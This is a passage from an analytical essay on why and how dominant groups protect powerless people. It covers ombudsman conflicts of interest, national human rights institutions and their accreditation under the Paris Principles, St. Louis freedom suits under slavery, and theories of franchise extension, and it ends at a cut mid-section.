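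Federal rules, set out in eCFR's *Conflicts of interest*, bar three kinds of organisation from running the programme: agencies that license or inspect homes, associations of homes, and bodies with a financial stake in a home. The rules allow other conflicts if the state finds a remedy, so an agency that sets payment rates, decides who enters or leaves a home, or acts as residents' guardian may still house the ombudsman. An ombudsman housed in a guardianship agency has the same conflict as Victoria's Public Advocate.

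The rules are meant to protect the ombudsman inside such an agency. She decides what goes into her annual report, controls how her office spends its money, and may lobby for changes in the law even if other state employees may not. But the Administration for Community Living confirms that her supervisor may also supervise programmes with conflicting duties. An ombudsman who knows this may be more cautious in her criticism, even if nobody tells her to be.

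Local ombudsmen can have the same difficulty. According to the Indiana Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program, most in Indiana work for local agencies on ageing or their subcontractors, although the State Ombudsman trains them and can withdraw their certification. Many such agencies also arrange or provide care, so an ombudsman may have to challenge a service that a colleague organised.

Moving the ombudsman's office within the government may not remove its conflicts of interest. When Delaware planned to transfer its ombudsman from the division on ageing to the office of the health secretary, the Delaware State Council for Persons with Disabilities (2011) welcomed the change but warned that conflicts could arise anywhere in the department. A non-profit organisation hosting the ombudsman is further from the officials it criticises, but a state agency decides whether to renew its contract.

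## National human rights institutions and the rules that keep them independent

A national human rights institution has the same conflict of interest as an ombudsman housed in a state agency, on a larger scale. Its job is to criticise the state, but the state passes the law that creates it, pays its staff and usually chooses its members. Linos and Pegram (2015) point out that the people an institution serves are often at risk from the state that set it up.

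Most of these institutions are commissions with several members, though some are ombudsmen with a human rights mandate. They typically comment on draft laws, publish reports, visit prisons and take complaints. In 1991 representatives of early institutions met in Paris and agreed on minimum standards, now called the Paris Principles. The UN General Assembly (1993) welcomed the Principles in a resolution that also recognised each state's right to choose its own framework. The Principles are not a treaty, so a state can ignore them without breaking international law.

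### How a government could stop a report

The Paris Principles require a constitution or a statute to set out who sits on a national human rights commission and what it may do. A president who created a commission by decree could abolish it the same way, for example to stop it from publishing a report on deaths in army jails. If the commission's membership and powers are set out in law, he would at least have to persuade parliament first.

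The Paris Principles call for national human rights institutions to have "as broad a mandate as possible", but many states still make exceptions for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. India's law lets its commission ask the government for a report on abuses by the armed forces, but not investigate them itself.

The president could also fill the commission with his supporters. To make this harder, members should, under the Principles, come from human rights groups, trade unions, professions such as law and medicine, universities, and different schools of religious and philosophical thought. Government departments may take part only as advisers. But the Principles do not specify who should choose the members, and a determined president can probably find lawyers and doctors who are loyal to him.

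The government could also dismiss the members who wrote the report. The Principles require an official act of appointment that fixes the length of each member's term. But they allow renewable terms, so a member who hopes for a second one has a reason to be lenient with the army.

Cutting a commission's budget may weaken it as effectively as a dismissal and attract less attention. Under the Principles, a commission should have enough money for its own staff and premises, free of financial control that might affect its independence, but they give no figure. In 2012 the Guardian reported that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission was having its workforce halved. The government was cutting spending in many places at the time. Such cuts are hard to judge because a minister can nearly always give an innocent reason for them.

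Finally, the president could withhold the death records, or insist that the commission examine only the cases he refers to it. Under the Principles, the commission may take up any question within its remit on its own initiative, hear anyone, obtain any document it needs and speak directly to the public.

The Principles are much weaker on individual complaints, saying only that an institution "may be authorized" to hear them. A state could therefore meet the standards with a commission that lectures on prison conditions but never takes up a prisoner's case.

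### Review by other commissions

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) checks whether its members meet the Paris Principles. Its accreditation committee has four members, one from a fully accredited institution in each region, and reviews every institution about every five years. The institution sends its founding law, budget and reports, and local campaign groups can send their own accounts. GANHRI gives A status for full compliance and B status for partial compliance. Its *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with A status as of November 2024.

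An institution with A status can vote and hold office in the alliance, and can speak at the UN Human Rights Council. One with B status can attend the alliance's meetings but not vote. If the committee recommends a downgrade, the institution keeps its A status for a year while it tries to show that it complies.

Article 16.2 of the alliance's statute allows the committee to open a special review before the usual five years are up if circumstances appear to have changed. GANHRI (2023) records that the committee opened special reviews of Russia and Myanmar early that year, about a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and two years after Myanmar's military coup.

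Reviewers who run commissions themselves know how governments pressure such bodies. They also know that the commission they are judging may one day judge theirs, which could make them lenient. In 2016 Qatar's committee kept its A status even though the campaign group Alkarama objected that it was not independent of the executive. But *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) lists downgrades for Sri Lanka in 2007, Honduras in 2010, Thailand in 2014 and Venezuela in 2015. Thailand's commission regained A status in 2022.

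### Do the safeguards work?

Linos and Pegram (2016) recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had, to find out how closely states follow the Principles. Both democracies and authoritarian states closely followed the firmly worded terms. When a task was worded flexibly, authoritarian states either ignored it or did less of it than before. They conclude that wording a task flexibly may be no better than leaving it out.

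Their 2017 study used the same data to examine which institutions are effective. It combined case studies with statistical analysis that took account of national income, trade and armed conflict. It found that formal safeguards contributed greatly to effectiveness, even in authoritarian states and countries in transition. The power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad support. For example, thousands of families would object if the president tried to close a commission that had recovered their unpaid pensions. If this is right, the compromise in Paris had a serious drawback, because it left one of the most useful powers optional.

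Complaint handling does little for wards who cannot complain. Australia's commission reached some of them through national inquiries, which reported on homeless young people in 1989 and on people with mental illness in 1993. Jensen (2018), in *Lessons from Research on National Human Rights Institutions*, lists such inquiries among four things that research treats as especially important, along with complaint handling, formal safeguards and public legitimacy.

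The sociologists Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez, by contrast, found no evidence that safeguards made institutions more effective. In the more than 120 countries they followed from 1981 to 2004, torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment declined about five years after a country founded an institution, whether the institution was strong or weak. Neither kind improved civil and political rights such as voting and free speech. Ramirez suggested to the Stanford Graduate School of Education that this may be because governments widely agree that torture is wrong, while some have little objection to restricting speech.

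Reported abuse rose in the first few years before it fell. Ramirez compared this with a new policy on sexual harassment, which brings more complaints at first because people feel able to report harassment. The explanation is plausible, but if the early figures partly measure people's willingness to report abuse, so do the later ones, and some of the decline could be due to people losing faith in reporting.

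Jensen sharply criticizes the study for counting traditional ombudsmen, many of whom have little to do with human rights, as national human rights institutions. Comparing such different bodies may reveal little about which safeguards matter. Jensen works for Denmark's institution, so he has some interest in the answer, but his objection is a good one. He thinks better of a 2017 study by Ryan Welch, which covered 153 countries from 1981 to 2007. Welch found that torture declined in states that had both ratified the UN Convention against Torture and set up an institution, and argued that the institutions made the treaty effective by supplying information.

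As in Carver and Handley's research on torture prevention, a government's wish to reform may explain both the strong institution and the lower rate of abuse. The results from authoritarian states are slight evidence against this explanation, since those governments are less likely to have wanted a strong critic, but some autocrats are more willing to reform than others.

The firm terms in the Principles partly address the problem, because a safeguard is weak evidence of a government's good intentions if nearly every state copies it. Granting an optional power is a choice, so the finding about complaints is the one most likely to reflect a government's willingness. It would help to study whether commissions improved after gaining the power to hear complaints only because of outside pressure.

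### South Korea after martial law

By law, the National Assembly chooses four of the 11 members of South Korea's human rights commission, the president four and the Chief Justice three. This split does not rule out packing, because if the president's party makes two of the Assembly's four choices, he and his party will have chosen a majority of six.

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted within hours to lift it and later impeached him. In February 2025 the commission, whose chairman Yoon had appointed, recommended guaranteeing Yoon's right to defend himself at his impeachment trial. Yoon did have that right, but he also had a team of lawyers and the support of a large party, and the commission's critics thought it should have been more concerned about the people martial law had threatened. GANHRI's committee announced a special review of the commission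 in March.

The commission voted in October 2026 to withdraw the recommendation (The Korea Times, 2026, *Rights watchdog scraps recommendation on Yoon's right to defense, plans apology*). It apologised on the second anniversary of martial law. According to Park Ji-won (2026), in *Rights commission apologizes for recommendation on Yoon's right to defense*, the commission admitted that, in making the recommendation, it had failed to recognise the harm martial law caused. A few days before the apology, Park Sang-hyuk (2026) reported for the news site Pressian that GANHRI had let the commission keep its A status and had advised it to work for an anti-discrimination law.

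The commission deserves credit for apologising, but the apology is weak evidence of independence. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, before the commission criticised its own decision, so a commission that sided with whoever was in power would have behaved in much the same way. The October vote also came only weeks before news of GANHRI's decision. Fear of a downgrade may have influenced the vote, though members could also have changed their minds.

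### India's commission under review

India has more human rights institutions than any other country. People's Watch, an Indian human rights organisation, counts 169 at national and state level, including separate ones for women, children and disadvantaged castes and tribes. The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) accredits only the National Human Rights Commission, which was set up in 1993.

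In 2019 India's parliament changed the rules for choosing the chair of the National Human Rights Commission. It opened the post, previously limited to former Chief Justices of India, to any retired Supreme Court judge, cut the term from five years to three, and allowed reappointment. The government said, correctly, that eligible candidates had been hard to find, but the changes also let it choose from a much longer list and reconsider its choice sooner. The selection committee includes two opposition leaders, whom the other members can outvote. In 2024 both dissented from the choice of the present chair. None of this clearly violates the Paris Principles, which require a fixed term but set no minimum length.

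GANHRI's reviewers have also objected to police officers working as the commission's investigators. If a woman's son died in a police station, a serving officer may investigate her complaint. Police officers know how to investigate a death, but they will usually return to the police afterwards and may not want a reputation for accusing colleagues.

Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026) lists formal concerns that the accreditation committee raised about India's National Human Rights Commission in 2011, 2016, 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In March 2025 the committee recommended downgrading the commission from A to B and gave it a year to improve. The commission challenged the recommendation and lost that December. GANHRI then postponed the final review from March to November 2026, and had apparently not announced a result by 5 December.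 In news reports of a judge's speech that week, *International Downgrading Of NHRC Shows Downslide Of Indian Human Rights Protection Framework* (Shrivastava, 2026) referred to a downgrading, while *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC* (Joshi, 2026) referred only to a recommendation.

The judge, Ujjal Bhuyan of the Supreme Court, questioned the reasons for the 2019 changes, according to Hindustan Times' *SC judge Justice Ujjal Bhuyan questions NHRC’s inaction during Manipur violence* (2026). He also said that the commission could have opened its own inquiry into the ethnic violence that broke out in 2023 in the north-eastern state of Manipur. The commission has some excuse, because the Supreme Court was itself dealing with the violence. But the power to act without a complaint is most useful when people have fled their homes and fear the local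 police, and no law required the commission to use it.

Bhuyan's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, is more favourable. In October he said that the commission had become a trusted place for people to take their grievances, according to Hindustan Times' *NHRC has grown into trusted address for aggrieved* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *So What's This Democracy We're Talking About?* (2026) finds that the government is weakening human rights commissions, along with the election commission and other watchdogs. Both could be partly right, because a commission can get compensation for a family after a death in custody and still avoid a subject that would embarrass the prime minister.

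India may lose votes in international human rights bodies if GANHRI downgrades the commission, according to ThePrint's *From Manipur to concerns about autonomy*. That would embarrass a government that cares about its standing abroad, but it would not directly help people in police custody.

### Commissions founded for show

Some critics think a commission with good formal safeguards can be worse than none, because an abusive government can point to it whenever foreigners complain. Indonesia's commission seemed to be an example when President Suharto, a dictator, created it in 1993, shortly before an international conference on human rights, and staffed it with generals. According to Ramirez, however, its members began to take the work at least somewhat seriously and identified prisoners the state was holding without a clear charge or trial. After a violent raid on an opposition party's headquarters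 in Jakarta in 1996, the commission contradicted the official account and reported that five people had died and others were missing.

Peru's ombudsman also probably went further than the government wanted. President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, and the constitution that followed created the office. It opened in 1996 under Jorge Santistevan, a lawyer. He led a committee whose work resulted in pardons for about 500 people wrongly convicted of terrorism. His staff also investigated complaints that state clinics had sterilised women, many of them poor and indigenous, without proper consent. Fujimori was still in power, but the law gave the ombudsman a fixed term, and only a two-thirds vote in Congress could remove him.

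In both countries, people inside a weak or suspect institution chose to use the powers they had. The safeguards made this less dangerous but could not have forced them to do it, as the Indian commission's caution over Manipur suggests. The two cases are well known partly because they are surprising, and nobody has counted how many commissions were set up for show and stayed that way. Cole and Ramirez's results suggest that Indonesia was not a complete exception, but their figures have the weaknesses already described.

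Closing every doubtful commission would be a mistake, since new members or a weaker president may make one effective. But a doubtful commission need not keep its A grade, which gives the government most of its protection from criticism. India's commission has kept its A through 15 years of warnings. GANHRI could downgrade such commissions sooner and restore the grade when they improve, as it did with Thailand's. A downgraded commission would keep its powers under national law, and its government would have less of that protection.

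## Freedom suits decided by members of the slaveholding class

Members of a human rights commission may be loyal to the president who chose them, but his government could still jail them. The judges and jurors who decided American freedom suits were in no comparable danger of being enslaved, because they were free white men in states that reserved slavery almost entirely for people of African descent. Many of them were slaveholders, but judges and juries still freed some of the people who sued.

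In a freedom suit, a person held as a slave asked a court to rule that they were legally free. Such suits began in the Chesapeake colonies in the mid-seventeenth century. Historians have studied the records of St. Louis, Missouri, especially closely. The city was just across the Mississippi River from the free state of Illinois.

### What a claimant could argue

Twitty (2016), in *Before Dred Scott*, counts 241 people who sued for their freedom in St. Louis between 1814 and 1860. At least 137 said they had lived on free soil, usually in Illinois or another part of the old Northwest Territory, where Congress had banned slavery in 1787. At least 71 claimed to have been free from birth, often because a child took its mother's status and their mothers were already entitled to freedom. At least 61 said an owner had freed them, for example in a will or by agreeing to let them buy their freedom.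 Some relied on more than one ground.

Nobody in Missouri could win by arguing that slavery itself was unlawful. A Massachusetts judge reportedly declared in 1783 that slavery was incompatible with his state's constitution, but courts in the slave states would not follow him. *The Long Road to Dred Scott* (Konig, 2006) quotes the Virginia judge St. George Tucker, who in 1806 refused to let his state's equality clause overturn property rights "by a side wind". A Missouri court could therefore free a woman because her owner had once taken her to live in Illinois, but leave her neighbour, who had never left Missouri, enslaved for life.

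The claimant sued her owner for assault and false imprisonment. Owners could lawfully confine and hit their slaves, so he would reply that she was his slave, and the jury had to decide whether she was. Neither side disputed the violence, as Konig explains in *The Persistence of Caste*.

### Rachel's suit

In 1834 a slave dealer, William Walker, was about to take a woman named Rachel and her small son down the Mississippi, probably to sell them in New Orleans. Rachel had belonged to an army officer, T. B. W. Stockton, who had kept her at two northern forts where slavery was illegal. She petitioned the St. Louis court.

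Missouri's laws of 1807 and 1824 let a person in her position sue without paying court fees. If the judge found her petition sufficient, he assigned her a lawyer and had to make sure she could meet with him. To protect her from retaliation during the case, the laws barred the owner from taking her out of the court's reach or subjecting her to "any severity" for having sued. If the judge doubted that the owner would obey, he could demand a bond. If the owner refused, the sheriff could hire her out and keep her wages for her in case she won. From 1824 she could also claim damages.

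The trial was less favourable to Rachel. She had to prove her case to twelve white men who owned property. Black witnesses could not testify when one side was white, so she needed testimony from white people who had known her at the forts. Stockton gave evidence that the army had ordered him there and that Rachel had only been his family's servant. Judge Luke Lawless ruled that if this was true, living at the forts had not freed her.

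Rachel appealed, and in 1836 the Missouri Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Justice Matthias McGirk pointed out that the army had required Stockton to live at the forts, but nobody had required him to keep a slave there. Rachel then sued for her son and won his freedom too, according to a St. Louis Beacon (2012) review of Anthony Sestric's book *57 Years*.

### Owners who evaded the courts

Some owners ignored the rules against removal. Dorinda sued in 1826, and the court ordered Avingdon Phelps to keep her in St. Louis. She wrote to her lawyer, Hamilton Gamble, that Phelps had "forced me on to Clarksville", in another county, and meant to keep her out of Gamble's reach. A claimant who could not get a letter out might have disappeared.

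Three years later James Duncan learned that a man named Vincent had sued him. He handcuffed Vincent, put an armed man in charge of him and paddled a canoe into the middle of the Mississippi, apparently believing that the court's power ended at the water's edge. A deputy sheriff eventually persuaded him to come ashore, and he took Vincent to the judge. Other owners got around orders not to remove a slave by selling the slave to someone else, who then removed him or her.

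The court's protection could also be unpleasant. An owner who would not give a bond might leave the claimant in the county jail. One jailer warned the judge that a woman held there might die. Some claimants did die before their cases ended, though it is unclear whether jail conditions killed them.

Mothers often had to go to court more than once. Many left their children out of their own suits because they feared reprisals or thought a jury might hesitate to take so much property from one owner. After winning, a mother could sue again as her child's next friend. Some modern courts require a next friend to have a close tie to the person they represent. A mother obviously had one, so owners sometimes denied that she was the child's mother.

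Polly Wash sued for herself and, in 1842, as next friend for her daughter Lucy. Lucy spent about a year and a half in jail waiting for her trial. Her lawyer at the trial was Edward Bates, who later became Abraham Lincoln's attorney general. By Lucy's account, he told the jurors, "I am a slave-holder myself", and then argued that Lucy was free because her mother had been free when Lucy was born. In effect, he was telling them that they could release her without turning against slavery, and they released her.

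Bates was not unusual in owning slaves while arguing for somebody's freedom, and many St. Louis lawyers took cases on both sides. Henry Geyer, who represented a woman named Winny in the suit that established Missouri's free-soil rule, later argued against Dred and Harriet Scott. But three lawyers, Gustavus Bird, Ferdinand Risque and Francis Murdoch, handled 75 freedom suits between them, more than a quarter of the total, and opposed one in court only once. Claimants often chose and paid their own lawyers, although the court would have assigned them one.

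### How many claimants won

The National Park Service's *Slavery and the Law* counts suits, Twitty counts people, and Sestric counts the verdicts he could find across Missouri. Lea VanderVelde, whose book Brophy (2017) reviews in *Slaves as Plaintiffs*, gives a figure for St. Louis cases that went to trial. Their results differ in large part because they use different denominators.

| Count | Total | Claimants' wins | Share |
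|---|---|---|---|
| National Park Service: St. Louis suits, 1810–1860 | 287 | 110 | 38% |
| Twitty: people who sued in St. Louis | 241 | 97 | 40% |
| Twitty: the same, leaving out 32 with unknown results | 209 | 97 | 46% |
| Sestric: known verdicts in Missouri | 168 | 85 | 51% |
| VanderVelde: St. Louis suits that went to trial | 91 | About half | About 50% |

If a suit ended because an owner sold the claimant downriver, it counts as a loss in the first row but would not appear in the last. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to a claimant's chances when she filed, while the higher ones better reflect how juries decided.

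Claimants won 21 of the first 26 verdicts in Sestric's table, up to 1825, and 64 of the 142 later ones (45%). They won none of the nine after 1848, but *Shifting Ground* (Kennington, 2015) reports that St. Louis judges and juries decided no case for a slaveholder between 1846 and 1860. Sestric's table covers the whole state and may record results after appeal. The Scotts, for example, lost in St. Louis in 1847, won there in 1850 and lost in the Missouri Supreme Court in 1852. Kennington's statement can be right only if it leaves out verdicts, like the one in 1847, that a new trial replaced.

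Loren Schweninger's *Appealing for Liberty* (2018) covers 2,023 freedom suits in fifteen slave states and the District of Columbia. Schweninger found that respected white lawyers, often slaveholders themselves, usually represented the claimants, and that they often won once a case reached the courtroom. Connolly (2019), reviewing the book, was struck by how many slaveholding lawyers, judges and witnesses put fairness and the rule of law above the interests of other slaveholders.

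Such results do not show that southern courts were fair to enslaved people in general. By the 1850s Missouri had almost 115,000 slaves, and the great majority had no claim that a court would hear. Those with a claim had to know the law, find white witnesses and risk a beating or sale. Many waited years after reaching St. Louis before they sued, presumably until they thought the risk worth taking. A judge could then reject a weak petition before trial. The claims that reached a jury were therefore probably much stronger than average, so even a court biased against claimants could have found for half of them.

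Selection could also work in the other direction. An owner who expected to lose might free a slave who threatened to sue, and that success would not appear in any count. If the strongest claims ended this way and the weakest were never filed, juries would mostly hear the doubtful ones, and each side might win about half the cases whether or not the jurors were fair.

Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. In an earlier study, *River of Injustice* (2009), Kennington found that claimants in St. Louis succeeded more often in the 1840s and 1850s, even though the law had become less favourable to them. She credits the city's growing population of antislavery immigrants. That may be right, but stricter rules would also raise the success rate by discouraging people with weaker claims.

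The few claimants who won would probably have remained slaves without the courts. But each verdict in their favour rested on the premise that other people were rightly slaves. The suits are therefore good evidence that members of a dominant class will sometimes enforce an exception against one of their own, but much weaker evidence that they will protect people the exception does not cover.

### A slaveholder's dissent

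In 1791 Gabriel Duvall, a Maryland lawyer who owned slaves, helped bring a suit for Edward Queen's freedom. The case depended on the status of his grandmother, Mary Queen, who had reached Maryland several decades earlier. Witnesses said they had heard from people who had since died that Mary arrived as a free woman and that a ship's captain sold her services for only seven years. A jury freed Edward in 1794, and many of his relatives then won their own suits.

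In 1810 Francis Scott Key, who later wrote the words of the American national anthem, sued in Washington, D.C., for the freedom of Mary's great-granddaughter Mina Queen and Mina's daughter Louisa. He offered much of the same evidence, but the judges excluded parts of it as hearsay (statements by people who are not in court to be questioned), and Mina and Louisa lost.

Duvall was by then a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the result in *Queen v. Hepburn* (1813). Fede describes the disagreement in *Not the Most Insignificant Justice*. Chief Justice John Marshall held that hearsay could not prove a specific fact that a witness might have seen, and that claims to freedom should follow the same rules as claims to any other right. Duvall, the only justice to write a dissent, replied that courts already accepted hearsay about family descent and old land boundaries because no living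 witness remained. He argued that freedom mattered more than land, and that people under a master's uncontrolled authority were "entitled to all reasonable protection". He predicted that the ruling would end nearly all claims of this kind.

Duvall had the better argument. Marshall's rule looked neutral but burdened freedom claimants more than landowners, because a landowner could prove his title with a deed, while Mary Queen's descendants had little evidence except what people remembered. Most southern courts that considered the question in freedom suits eventually agreed with Duvall. But his rule did not always help claimants, because owners could use hearsay too. Charles Mahoney, another of Duvall's clients, lost after eleven years of litigation when a jury apparently believed the other side's stories about his ancestor. His owner freed him two years later.

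Duvall's motives are harder to judge. He had worked on the Queen family's case, and some of the hearsay came from his own relatives, so he may have been defending his old evidence as much as a principle. He owned 36 slaves when he died. In 1828 Key won a freedom suit against him on behalf of a family he held as slaves.

Maryland's legislators made freedom suits harder to win. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to petitions for freedom in early Washington, they moved the cases in 1793 from the state's General Court to county courts, where slaveholders had more influence over judges and juries. In 1796 they also limited appeals to questions of law.

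### The end of the free-soil rule

Missouri's rule on free soil came from Winny's case. Her owners, the Whitesides, had kept her in Illinois for three or four years before moving to Missouri. The trial judge, Nathaniel Beverley Tucker, was the son of the Virginia judge St. George Tucker and an ardent supporter of slavery. But he told the jury that Winny was free if the Whitesides had intended to make Illinois their home. She won, and the Missouri Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Winny v. Whitesides* (1824). It added that bringing her to a slave state had not made her a slave again, a principle lawyers called "once free, always free".

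Owners then looked for ways to use slaves in Illinois without living there, and the court rejected several of these. Lucinda Carrington said she was only passing through Illinois, but she hired out a woman named Julia there. McGirk held in 1833 that a traveller could stop for something like a flooded river, a broken wagon or serious illness, but not for mere convenience. In *Rachel v. Walker*, the court applied much the same reasoning to army officers.

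By 1845 McGirk and George Tompkins, the other main defender of the rule, had left the court. That year the legislature required claimants to post a bond for costs and took away their right to damages and to the wages they earned while their cases were pending. It also repealed the provision that let them seek habeas corpus if the owner locked them up or attacked them during that time. Two years later the court said in *Charlotte v. Chouteau* that a slave state should not encourage growth in the number of free Black people.

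Dred and Harriet Scott sued in 1846. An army doctor, John Emerson, had taken Dred to Illinois and to Fort Snelling, one of the forts where Rachel had lived, so the precedents strongly favoured them. They lost the first trial because they had not properly proved that Emerson's widow held them as slaves. A second jury freed them.

In *Scott v. Emerson* (1852) the Missouri Supreme Court reversed that verdict and abandoned the rule. Justice William Scott wrote that "times now are not as they were". He argued that hostility to slavery had taken hold in other states and threatened to destroy the government, and that Missouri should do nothing to gratify it. Hamilton Gamble, once Dorinda's lawyer and now a judge, dissented. He replied that legal principles do not change when public feeling does, and that the earlier judges had decided these cases when nobody was agitated about them.

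Gamble was right about the law, but his last point helps to explain why the court abandoned the rule. In 1824 the rule freed people held by a few owners who had been careless about where they lived. By 1852 many slaveholders saw any respect for free states' laws as a threat to slavery itself, and Missouri's voters now elected the judges.

The Scotts tried the federal courts, which could hear disputes between citizens of different states. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black Americans, free or enslaved, could not be citizens of the United States, and that the founders had regarded them as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". The Scotts' lawyer had reminded the court of *Le Grand v. Darnall* (1829), in which Darnall, whose mother was a slave, had sued Le Grand, a white man, in federal court without objection. Taney had been Le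 Grand's lawyer, and Duvall had written the opinion, which confirmed that Darnall was free.

A judge's private conduct was evidently a poor guide to how he would rule. As a young lawyer, Taney had represented people claiming their freedom and called slavery an evil. He also freed his own slaves, except those he thought could not support themselves, while Duvall kept his.

### In court after slavery

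Black southerners continued to win cases after emancipation, even when white southerners had regained political control. In *From slave to litigant*, Milewski examined more than 600 cases in the higher courts of eight southern states between 1865 and 1920 and found that Black litigants won most of their civil cases against whites.

These litigants could sue in their own names, so they were not wards as Rachel or Lucy had been. Most of their cases concerned wills, property and business dealings. Selection is an even greater problem for these figures than for the freedom suits, because a case had to survive a trial and an appeal to be included. Still, white judges often ruled for them against white opponents, even while southern states were taking away Black citizens' right to vote. These victories may have been possible partly because they posed so little threat, since a judge could give a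 Black farmer his land without giving him any say in who governed.

### Officials who spoke for slaves

A claimant in St. Louis needed leave from a judge, but could then sue in her own name. In ancient Rome, a person held as a slave could not be a party to a case, so a free citizen, the *adsertor libertatis*, had to claim freedom on the person's behalf. Early Roman procedure required each side to put up a sum of money, which the loser forfeited. The jurist Gaius explains that the law kept this sum low in freedom cases, however valuable the slave, to avoid burdening the *adsertor*. The emperor Constantine later ordered that if people who had been living as free were claimed as slaves and had no *adsertor*, officials should lead them around in public with a notice that they needed one. Justinian abolished the requirement for an *adsertor* in the sixth century. No surviving court records show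 how often such claims succeeded, but Constantine's order suggests that some people could not find a citizen willing to help.

In Spanish Cuba, a town officer called the *síndico* represented slaves among his other duties. He usually came from the propertied families that owned them. Much of his work concerned the price of freedom. Under regulations of 1842, slaves who paid at least 50 pesos towards their price gained the right to buy themselves in instalments. If a slave and owner could not agree on the price, the owner named one valuer, the *síndico* named another for the slave, and a judge could appoint a third if those two disagreed. To buy their freedom this way, slaves did not have to prove that they had been free all along, as claimants in Missouri did, but they had to reach the *síndico*. This was much easier for a laundress in Havana than for a field worker on a distant sugar estate.

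Britain created protectors of slaves in the 1820s, beginning with Trinidad in 1824, and extended the system to other colonies that London ruled directly, including Berbice in South America and the Cape in southern Africa. A protector heard complaints, attended court cases involving slaves, helped people buy their freedom and sent regular reports to London. Slaves could complain to him about food, working hours or a flogging, which they could not do in a freedom suit, so he could help people whose enslavement was legal.

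Complaining was still dangerous. In Berbice, where many slaves' complaints survive in writing, officials fined the plantation manager in some cases, but in others they decided the complaint was unfounded and had the complainant flogged. A field worker with no witness except other slaves would have had good reason to keep quiet.

The protectors had an advantage over Missouri's judges because they answered to the government in London, which in 1830 barred them from owning slaves. Jamaica and Barbados, where planters controlled the elected assemblies, resisted having independent protectors.

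## Why members of a dominant class enforce the rights of the powerless

In 1833 the British Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. No member was ever likely to become a slave, and dozens had money in plantations. Economists, historians and lawyers have attributed such decisions to moral conviction, fear, rivalry, family feeling, shared interests and the need to keep the law credible.

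Several of these motives can operate at once, but they don't all help the same people. Some help only people who have a little power, such as the ability to riot, so they may protect farm labourers but not babies.

### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. The elites did this even though they knew the poor could use the vote to tax them.

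In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that can overthrow it only in some years, for instance during a slump. Any given year has probability *q* of being one of these. When one comes, the rich can pay the poor to stay quiet or give them the vote for good. If *q* is 0.9, payments are nearly as good as the vote, because the poor can insist on them in nine years out of ten. If *q* is 0.1, the poor expect the payments to stop as soon as the danger passes, so they'll revolt unless they get something permanent. The rich therefore have to give them the vote when *q* is below some threshold.

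This leads to the odd prediction that a well-organised working class is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think it explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Swing riots, a wave of unrest among English farm labourers that began in August 1830. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted the number within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament. After allowing for how each constituency had voted in 1830, they found that candidates who favoured reform did better where more riots had occurred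 nearby. On the most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the increase in the reformers' share of seats.

Riots might also have broken out in places that were turning towards reform anyway. The unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate the effect of the riots. This made the estimated effect two to five times as large. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, replies that the two sets of estimates differ because the riots' effect varied from place to place and was nonlinear. He concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claim that fear of revolution won the election for the reformers.

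Even if Aidt and Franck are right, the reform did not give the vote to the labourers who rioted. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6% by adding householders and tenants with property above a certain value. An elite that fears one group may share power with another whose support makes the elite safer.

Evidence from Russia gives mixed support to Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In 1864 the tsar created elected local assemblies and fixed the number of seats for peasants in each district. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) found that peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that unrest should have helped peasants get schools more where they had no assembly than where they had one, and the school records suggest the opposite.

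Enslaved people sometimes had this kind of power. Tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which probably hastened abolition. But if *q* is zero, the rich in the model never pay anything or share power. Small children and people with severe dementia are in that position permanently.

### Rivalry within the elite

An elite may also share power because some of its members are unhappy with how it governs. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) starts from the patronage that dominated British politics before 1832, when some boroughs had only about 100 voters. A candidate with £1,000 could give 50 supporters there £20 each. In a town with 10,000 voters, the same sum would give 5,000 supporters four shillings each, and a promise to build sewers might win more votes. Rich voters who got no favours therefore had a reason to want a larger electorate.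 If they outnumber those who do get favours, a majority of the elite will vote for reform even if nobody threatens them.

British towns badly needed sewers. Cholera killed about 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it spread beyond poor districts. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for drains, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell after 1832, which does not fit well with the theory that the rich were buying off the poor. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may also have contributed.

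In this account, the excluded need no power beforehand, but they must be able to vote once they have the right, which rules out infants. Wards can still benefit from what other voters want, as a baby does from clean water. But the rough handling of nursing home residents does not spread to people outside the home, as disease from dirty water can, so other voters do not gain in the same way from stopping it.

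Competition between political parties can help wards without any change in who votes. An opposition party can embarrass the government by exposing beatings in a children's home, and the children don't have to do anything, but this works only if voters care.

### Relatives, and the chance of becoming a ward

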